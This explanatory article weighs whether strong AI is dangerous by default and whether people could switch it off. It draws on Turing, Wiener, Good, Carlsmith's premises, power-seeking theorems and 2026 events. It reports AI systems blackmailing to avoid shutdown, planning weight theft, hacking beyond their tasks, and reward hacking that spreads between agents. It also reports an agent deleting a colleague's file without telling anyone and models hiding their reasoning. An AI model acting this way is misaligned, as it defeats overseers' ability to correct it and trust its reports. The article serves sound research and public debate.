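# Is strong AI dangerous by default, and could it be switched off?

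## What the dispute is about

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the best humans at most intellectual tasks. The dispute is about what such a system would do and whether people could stop it. It leaves aside consciousness, although philosophers long used the same term for a machine with a mind. Some researchers hold that strong AI would be dangerous by default, meaning that it would probably cause catastrophic harm unless its makers succeeded at work aimed specifically at preventing that harm. Others find this far-fetched. They see AI as a tool that needs a building full of expensive chips to run, and they think someone can switch it off if it goes wrong.

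Public exchanges on this question are usually brief. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI to pursue the aims its developers intend) at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at above 10%. Franzen (2026) recounted this in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* and replied that he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. The reply that a dangerous AI could be unplugged also has expert support, at least for a system in a known place. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." He called a global cutoff almost impossible.

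The tool view is older than today's systems. In the World Economic Forum's *Should we be worried by advanced AI?* (2015), David Tuffley, who teaches applied ethics at Griffith University, predicted that people would come to regard strong AI as "simply a tool", provided developers built it under legally enforceable safety protocols. People who call strong AI dangerous by default could accept much of this, since the condition is close to the special work they are asking for.

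### Four questions in one argument

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering four different questions. The first is whether a strong AI would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue harmful aims its developers and users did not intend. The reply "It is only a tool" addresses only this question, because a tool has no aims that outlast its use. The second is whether the system would try to prevent, delay or avoid a shutdown. The third is whether people could physically stop it anyway, which depends on cables, chips, network connections and the number of places where it is running. The fourth is how much warning people would get before the harm was done.

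A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. An operator can correct a system that has harmful aims but does not resist, provided the operator notices the problem. A system with no aims of its own can still do great damage if it carries out a badly chosen instruction quickly enough. Even a perfect off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it.

The sceptics' reply that people could pull the plug deserves serious consideration. If people could always stop the system, and would always know in time that they should, its aims would matter much less. But the people who offer this reply mostly discuss whether the power could be cut, and it also depends on people knowing in time that they should cut it.

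Franzen's worry, an AI that obeys a murderous owner, falls outside all four questions. Such an AI does what its owner intends, and the owner controls the off switch. This danger may well be the larger one at present, but it is compatible with any view of what a strong AI would do on its own.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The argument is about as old as the electronic computer, and the tool view is older. It goes back to Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951) discussed this view in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk for the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. He accepted it as a description of how people then used computers, but denied that it held for every way they could be used. He granted that a machine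 carries out its orders, but argued that the people who give the orders need not understand what will follow, just as a gardener can get a plant from a seed without understanding germination.

Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that if machines came to think better than people, we should feel greatly humbled as a species, even if we kept them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not examine whether turning off the power would work. The talk also contains an early form of the point about hardware. Turing guessed that imitating a brain would take either a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer, one of the first machines of its kind, or a big advance in storing information. He considered this a technical and financial obstacle, and thought the lack of a suitable program was more fundamental. He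 called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and placed it within the next thousand years.

Nine years later Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did examine the switch in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He set out to refute the popular belief that people can interfere at any moment with a machine they have made. He argued that machines act faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so people may not understand what a machine is doing until long after it has finished. To avert a disaster, an operator must be able to change the machine's course and also know when to do so. If the machine works through its data faster than the operator can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

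Wiener compared this operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. Perhaps his better example is the owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to until it was too late. Wiener's remedy was to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", which returns the problem to choosing the right aims.

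His evidence was thin by present standards. It consisted mainly of checkers (draughts) programs that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play but were still clumsy in the endgame. His point about speed still holds, though, because it does not depend on how clever the machine is.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, added a further step in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, a higher bar than strong AI. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".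 Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage nearly always drop this condition, and the version in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* stops just before it. The omission changes the meaning a good deal. Good expected the machine itself to tell people how to control it, which helps only if it is already docile when they ask. Even so, his paper opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

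### What a model is, and where it runs

Turing's switch suits a computer in one room. Today's AI systems are physically different, and the dispute about switching them off is hard to follow without a few terms.

A model is a very large mathematical function. Text or images go in as numbers and a prediction comes out, which for a chatbot is the next word or piece of a word. What the function computes depends on numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Training produces the weights. Developers start with random numbers, have the model predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the actual text, and adjust every weight slightly to improve the prediction. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Later, they reward the model for answers that people rate highly, or for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes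 its tests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so Turing's seed describes the process better than Lovelace's dictum does.

Running a model means using the finished weights to do work. Training and running both use accelerators, specialised chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. A data centre is a building that houses thousands of these chips, with their power supply, cooling and network connections. Training a leading model takes a great many accelerators for weeks or months, but developers do it once per model. Running one copy takes far fewer, and an operator can run many copies at once from the same weights.

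Switching off an AI model is complicated because its weights are a file that can be copied. Cutting the power to a data centre stops the copies running there but doesn't affect copies of the weights elsewhere. Anyone who has the weights and enough accelerators can start the model again in another building. People already use open-weight models this way, because anyone can download the weights.

An agent is a system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal, with little human input between them. It is usually built around an ordinary model running in a loop. Software passes the goal to the model, which outputs a command, such as running a search or changing a file. The software executes the command and returns the result, and the model outputs the next command. The loop can run for hours or days. Wiener's worry about pace applies much more directly to an agent than to a chatbot,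 which stops after each answer until a person replies.

As of late 2026, the leading models write software, hold conversations and work for long stretches as agents, alone or in groups that divide up a job. Turing thought that by the end of the twentieth century a machine might answer typed questions so well that an examiner could hardly tell it from a person, and chatbots now do this routinely. The models also do things nobody told them to do. Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, told the BBC that during the summer agents had coordinated with each other, had sometimes acted against their instructions, and in some cases had hacked out of one company and into others. He added that a year earlier researchers had seen lying and escape attempts only in simulations (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). AI is also doing more of the work of building its own successors, which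 is the first step of Good's argument.

### September 2026

These developments, and the reaction of people inside the companies, turned a specialists' quarrel into a political one. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic. He had worked earlier at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and said that "neither company is acting responsibly". Hubinger's estimate followed. It was a personal judgement, and his colleague Clark said he did not share it and that such figures were not that useful.

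Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a global AI slowdown on Saturday 12 September, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wrote that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face's. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. This is a forecast, but if it is even roughly right, people have little warning.

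By "pacing" Amodei meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they had. He was not proposing a halt. His plan starts with evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's, a step Anthropic committed to on its own. The next step is common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and the last is coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown when others proposed one in 2023 because, he explained, models were then too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had nothing worth studying in the time gained. He thinks current models do give researchers something worth studying.

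Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run the rival companies SpaceX and OpenAI, quickly backed the call. On Monday 14 September the BBC published its interview with Clark. He asked whether the law should require every company to have a kill switch, a way to stop an AI quickly, and whether a third party should be able to verify it. He said most AI companies already had ways to shut their systems down. A bill on the subject, introduced that summer, was before Congress.

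President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, went further and called extinction by AI a story that the industry has imposed. The left was divided, according to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and AI whistleblowers warned of grave risks to humanity, while many on the left dismissed such warnings as "criti-hype", an exaggeration of AI's power that benefits the companies selling it.

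The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable and is a good argument for letting outsiders write the rules. But it doesn't help answer any of the four questions, because a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be correct. Coxon also gave up his job to give his warning.

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

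Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten humanity's existence. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned, in a sample of 1,202. Some 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Both polls followed weeks of alarming headlines, which may have raised the numbers, and neither is evidence about the risk itself. Respondents also leaned towards Franzen's view of where the danger lies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans by itself.

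## What "dangerous by default" means and the argument for it

A default is what happens unless somebody intervenes, so whether strong AI is dangerous by default depends on how much intervention the speaker assumes. Some people mean that strong AI would probably cause a catastrophe if nobody tried to make it safe (the no-effort reading). Others mean that it would probably do so even if developers kept up their current safety work (the ordinary-effort reading). A few mean that it would do so whatever anyone did (the any-effort reading).

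### Who means what

The no-effort reading is a weak claim. Most engineers would accept that a passenger aircraft, too, is dangerous unless people work to make it safe. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) began the modern version of the argument, wrote about tendencies that goal-seeking systems will show "unless explicitly counteracted", and he thought careful designers could counteract them. Tuffley's version of the tool view, with its condition about safety protocols, is compatible with this reading. A person can accept the no-effort reading without being very worried, provided the safety work is easy and everyone does it.

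The serious disagreement is about whether strong AI would be dangerous given ordinary safety effort. Amodei calls for pacing because he thinks today's safety work may fall short at today's speed of development, and that more time would help. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) limit their claim to superintelligence, a system well beyond strong AI, built with anything like present techniques and understanding, although the title suggests that no amount of effort would be enough. They want governments to halt development until understanding improves, so they evidently think better understanding could help. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, comes closer to saying that no effort would be enough, because he argues that nobody could keep a superintelligence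 under control indefinitely. Few others defend that view, although critics sometimes write as if everyone who worries about AI held it.

"By default" is also used to describe incentives rather than outcomes. According to *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a smarter-than-human AI would by default have a strong incentive to bide its time and conceal its plans. A further argument has to show that the AI would act on that incentive. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI testing company Gray Swan, uses the phrase to describe how a product behaves when its developer releases it. "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default," he said, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. This default includes all the developer's safety training, which Omohundro's leaves out.

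### The argument in five premises

With those differences set aside, the case for danger has a fairly stable shape:

1. Someone will build strong AI.
2. Many of these systems will act as agents.
3. Training will not reliably give them the aims their developers intend.
4. Most unintended aims favour gaining and keeping power, whatever else they favour.
5. Nobody will correct the problem before the harm is beyond repair.

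If all five hold, a catastrophe is likely. Omohundro supplied an early form of the fourth premise. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument most of its present form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which has a chapter on whether the default outcome is doom. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis defends the third premise against the objection that a clever enough system would work out what is right and then do it.

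Carlsmith (2021) gives the fullest premise-by-premise treatment in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith explained why the argument depends so heavily on the fourth premise. Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the cleaners. An agent with harmful aims and a reason to seek power would work against the people trying to stop it. That makes it a different kind of problem from a faulty machine, so comparisons with aircraft are of limited use.

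### Building strong AI, and building it as an agent

Carlsmith's version of the argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans. Their model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. He expected strong incentives to build such systems, since an assistant that can finish a long task is worth more than one that waits for instructions at every step.

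Companies now sell agents of this general kind, so the second premise needs less defence than it did in 2021. The main objection to it, which is part of the tool view, is that such a system still has no aims of its own, however active it appears.

A popular argument for both premises compares humans with chimpanzees. According to this argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, so they should hesitate before building something cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A more serious problem with the comparison is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people choose a great deal about how they build AI. How much those choices help depends on the third premise.

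### Whether training gives a system the intended aims

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the argument that developers cannot write a model's aims in directly, because they do not write its behaviour line by line. Any aim that leads to the rewarded behaviour will earn the reward, including aims that diverge from the intended one as soon as circumstances change. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who left many descendants but produced people who like sweet food and then invented calorie-free sweeteners.

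One way to argue that this is probable is to count the aims a trained system could have. Developers can check a system's behaviour only in the situations that training covers. A huge number of possible aims would produce perfect behaviour in those situations and different behaviour elsewhere, and only a few of them are what the developers wanted. On this argument, a trained system probably has an aim that its developers did not want.

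Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, disputed this step in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They noted that the same reasoning would prove that trained neural networks never work on new data. Of the functions that fit any set of training examples, far more give nonsense elsewhere than give sensible answers. Yet networks routinely give sensible answers to questions that were not in their training data. Training evidently favours some of the possibilities over others, so a count that ignores this cannot predict much.

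Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a similar objection to a mathematical argument by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that earn the best possible score in training. Thorstad gives the example of a person who has learned not to steal and comes across an unattended albino snake. The person will walk away, even though nobody taught them about albino snakes in particular. Adding more bad options, such as using the snake to scare children, does not make walking away much less likely. Current models also learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them very reliably to new cases.

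Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. They said the count should cover the programs a network could end up running, with more weight on simple ones. Programs that memorise the training data and give nonsense elsewhere would then count for little because they are complicated, while programs with a wrong but simple aim would still count. This is a fair repair, but it makes the conclusion depend on which aims training actually favours instead of on how many bad aims there are. People have to find out which aims training favours by experiment.

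Belrose and Pope also made a positive case in *AI is easy to control* (2023), putting the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. Developers can read and alter every weight in a model, run the same test on it thousands of times, and undo any change that turns out badly. No parent or government has that kind of access to a human mind. Critics usually reply that developers can read a weight without knowing what it does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team for studying the inner workings of models long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down. Belrose and Pope are right that developers have this access, but developers still can't use it to tell reliably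 what goals a model has.

### Whether unintended aims favour power

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to corner the copper market would both be more likely to succeed with more money and computers, and less likely to succeed if someone rewrote their goals. Both would therefore have reason to seek resources and protect their goals, even without a survival instinct or a wish to dominate.

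The best-known mathematical support is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2019, final version 2021). The paper uses a standard model of decision-making, the finite Markov decision process, which has a fixed number of states, a set of actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time.

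A small example shows how the result works. Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. The left door leads to a single final state, such as being switched off. The right door leads to a corridor where the agent can choose among three other final states. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is behind the right door. So going right is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions. With *n* final states on the right and one on the left, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99. None of these reward functions includes a term for survival, but staying on is usually optimal because being off is only one of many final states.

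Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the long-run outcomes one action leaves open include a copy of all those another leaves open, plus others, the first action is optimal for most reward functions, provided the agent gives the distant future enough weight. "Most" here means that if you shuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least half of the resulting functions favour the action with more options.

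They defined the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an agent could expect to get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. In the example with the doors, if the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 3/4 and the single ending a power of 1/2. Optimal agents do not always seek power under this definition, because gaining it can be a detour. An appendix gives a small example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, and the move towards more power is optimal less often.

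People have drawn much bigger conclusions from this theorem than it supports. It covers optimal policies in a finite world, and trained networks are not optimal. It also counts reward functions, which developers do not draw at random, so it has the same weakness that Belrose and Pope found in counting aims. The power it describes is the ability to reach many states, and the mathematics does not represent people or their losing control of their future.

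*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, removed one of these limits by showing that the tendency does not require optimality. It appears in many decision-makers that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a setting, as long as most of those outcomes require power. The result still depends on counting settings. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking in trained systems only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function they were trained on. In an essay the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that trained systems generally do not do this, so he doubts that his own theorem's main condition holds for real systems. He wrote that reward shapes a system's habits without necessarily becoming its goal.

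Philosophers have since challenged the thesis itself. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2025), J. Dmitri Gallow supposed that an agent's basic desires were random and asked which choices rationality would still favour. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, and keep more choices open later, but no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these results only weakly support a prediction of catastrophe. Nathaniel Sharadin, also writing in 2025, questioned the idea that power "promotes" a goal. Philosophers disagree about what promotion is. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be in some baseline case. Sharadin argued that neither of the leading accounts supports Bostrom's frightening conclusion.

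Gallow's result supports more of the argument for danger than it may seem to. An agent that tends to preserve its desires and keep its options open has a reason to dislike correction, and its operator needs to be able to correct it. But the result weakens the further inference that such an agent would grab all the resources it can reach.

Another objection is more relevant to how developers build these systems. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, and one may be to respect people's wishes. Seeking power could help with one goal but still be a bad choice overall. The argument also has to hold in the cases that matter, where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would undermine a great many of the goals an agent might have.

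One reply is that Carlsmith's argument requires only some of the deployed systems to seek power, so showing that many would not does not refute it. Another is that a system's concern for people protects them only if it outweighs the system's other goals when they conflict. But whether a system has such a concern, and how strong it is, depends on its training. The fourth premise therefore relies on the third much more than Bostrom's presentation suggests.

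For years the fourth premise had little support besides theory. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which looked for evidence for premises like Carlsmith's, found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It has 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and 25 of them combined overreach with deception. The list doesn't show how often this happens, since nobody knows how many runs passed without incident, and going beyond the scope of a task falls far short of seeking power over humanity. Still, small-scale examples of what was missing in 2023 have started to appear.

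### Whether anyone would correct the problem in time

Companies test their models, fix what they find and test again. The fifth premise requires this process to fail. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that it is already failing, because companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights and explained each case away by saying the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived.

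Anthropic provides a good counterexample. In 2025 its researchers found that Claude 4 and other companies' models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid a shutdown. They looked for the cause and changed the training, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same tests, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The process of correction worked as it should here, but researchers could see the failure, and the model was too weak to do much damage. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the opposing fear in the AI safety community, that alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists.

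### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith put a number on each step. He used six premises, all about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, which is what allows him to multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. The table also shows what that chance would be if one premise were certain and the others stayed the same.

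| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 7.9% |
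| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 12.8% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The first premise was uncertain in 2021. Anyone who now considers it settled can set it to 1, which gives a total of about 8%. The total is most sensitive to the two premises at 40%, that alignment is much harder and that the problem grows to full disempowerment. With the first premise at 1, halving either probability lowers the total to about 4%, and doubling it raises the total to about 16%. The disempowerment premise depends heavily on whether people can stop a system that has gone wrong.

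In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even if he had become certain of the first two premises, his earlier estimates for the other four would multiply to only 9.9%. So unless he changed his method, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of those four.

Carlsmith's estimate is less precise than it looks. He called it highly unstable and warned that he was assigning subjective probabilities to imprecise claims in a long argument. Yudkowsky has complained that people who split a claim into many stages tend to lower the probability a little at each one, and so reach a small number whatever the truth is. When other researchers assigned their own probabilities to the same premises, Soares ended up above 75% and Thorstad far below 0.01%. The exercise shows where people differ but doesn't bring them to agree.

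Carlsmith's figure also allows for the safety work he expected people to do, so it fits something like the ordinary-effort reading, in which "dangerous by default" means that catastrophe is probable despite ordinary effort. He finds the danger disturbing, but even a 10% chance does not make catastrophe probable, so his estimate does not support the claim that strong AI is dangerous by default in that sense.

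### How well training works in 2026

Researchers can now test the third premise directly, and the easiest thing to measure is cheating. An agent reward hacks when it fools the check on its work instead of doing the work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

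Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal gives some of the figures in between: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 16.6% to 44.1% for the four open-weight models, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's xAI. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences between neighbouring models in the ranking mean little. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise.

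This means the ordinary-effort reading has no single level of effort to refer to. A customer who picks one of the worst models gets an agent that cheats about half the time, while another company's product rarely cheats. The low scores are evidence against the any-effort reading, at least for this fault in present systems. We can learn little from them about what happens with no effort, because every company on the list does some safety training. An agent can score low either because it works honestly or because it recognises that it is being tested.

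Other measurements show the same unevenness on a smaller scale. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found reward hacking rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers attributed the cheating to training methods. If so, developers can change this behaviour, and the danger does not simply rise with capability.

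The models understand the task when they cheat. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code even though they showed that they knew the user didn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) stresses that agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the grader and refer to the instructions they are ignoring. This fits well with the third premise, that a system could know what people intend and pursue something else.

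Scores for single agents may also understate the problem. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Good behaviour in a model working alone is therefore weak evidence of how a large group of copies will behave together.

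#### Training that carries over, and training that does not

Kutasov and colleagues asked why Claude 4 had misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. They concluded that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model had tools and a task, it fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. The company had in effect made no specific effort to prepare the model for such situations, so this is about as close as anyone has come to testing the no-effort reading. The result supports a mild version of that reading. It also counts against the idea that an AI's aims are drawn at random from a vast space, because the model's behaviour came from human writing.

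The researchers first tried the obvious remedy. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas much like the test, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. They then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best test-like training with a twenty-eighth of the data, and it also improved behaviour on a broader audit. Training on cases like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving results on the separate audits, so a developer who trains this way makes a fault harder to see and leaves most of it in place.

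In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefit of such documents lasted through later training by reward. These results support doubts about the any-effort reading and show that ordinary effort can improve a lot within a year. But Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, and say that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved.

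Lindsey, writing at the same company seven months later, was more pessimistic. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test, and their better methods were exceptions that took much trial and error to find. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents working as researchers had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, but it had not tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

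Of these findings, Lindsey's remark best supports the ordinary-effort reading, because it comes from people who do this work and describes what usually happens. It doesn't support the any-effort reading, since training that often fails to carry over sometimes does. The harder problem may be telling whether training has carried over. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers who check their work by reading that reasoning will see less of what they need to check.

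## The view that AI is only a tool

This training wouldn't matter much if AI were only a tool, because it would have no aims for developers to get wrong. But people who call AI a tool may mean any of four things. Some mean that AI has no desires and so can't turn on anyone. Some mean that engineers can build it to give answers and leave the acting to people. Others mean that the real danger is the people who use it, or that AI, like electricity, will spread slowly enough for institutions to cope. These claims need separate tests, because evidence against one often doesn't count against the others.

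### Whether danger requires desire

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In their view, humans have both because they evolved as social animals that competed with each other, but a machine could be intelligent without that urge. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

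Resilience's *A fragile frankenstein* (2024), an essay by Bart Hawkins Kreps, argues that will comes from the body. Kreps describes a cat whose determination to get outdoors every morning comes from hunger, fear and curiosity, and he sees nothing to suggest that AI systems will develop motivations of their own. He agrees with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks it most pragmatic to treat AI as "a tool, not a creature". Lanier does not take this to mean that AI is safe. He accepts that people might design or use it so badly that it causes human extinction, but he would blame those people rather than the AI.

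The argument that strong AI is dangerous is about behaviour, and a machine can pursue a target without desires or feelings. A guided missile compares its heading with the target's position many times a second and steers to reduce the difference, so it turns when the target turns. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, used a target-seeking torpedo as its example of a machine with a purpose. German submarines of that period carried a torpedo that steered towards the sound of propellers. Crews who fired it had orders to dive and keep quiet, because it could home in on their own boat.

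A chess program is a better comparison for AI, because it plans. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used one to separate three ways of predicting what a machine will do. You can work from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance), work from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or assume that it has a goal and some information and ask what a sensible player would do (the intentional stance). Only the intentional stance is useful to someone playing against a good chess program, because they have no time to trace the code. Dennett went on to argue that having beliefs and desires amounts to little more than being reliably predictable in this way. Many philosophers disagree, but the argument for danger doesn't depend on who is right, because the program will make the same moves whether or not it really has desires.

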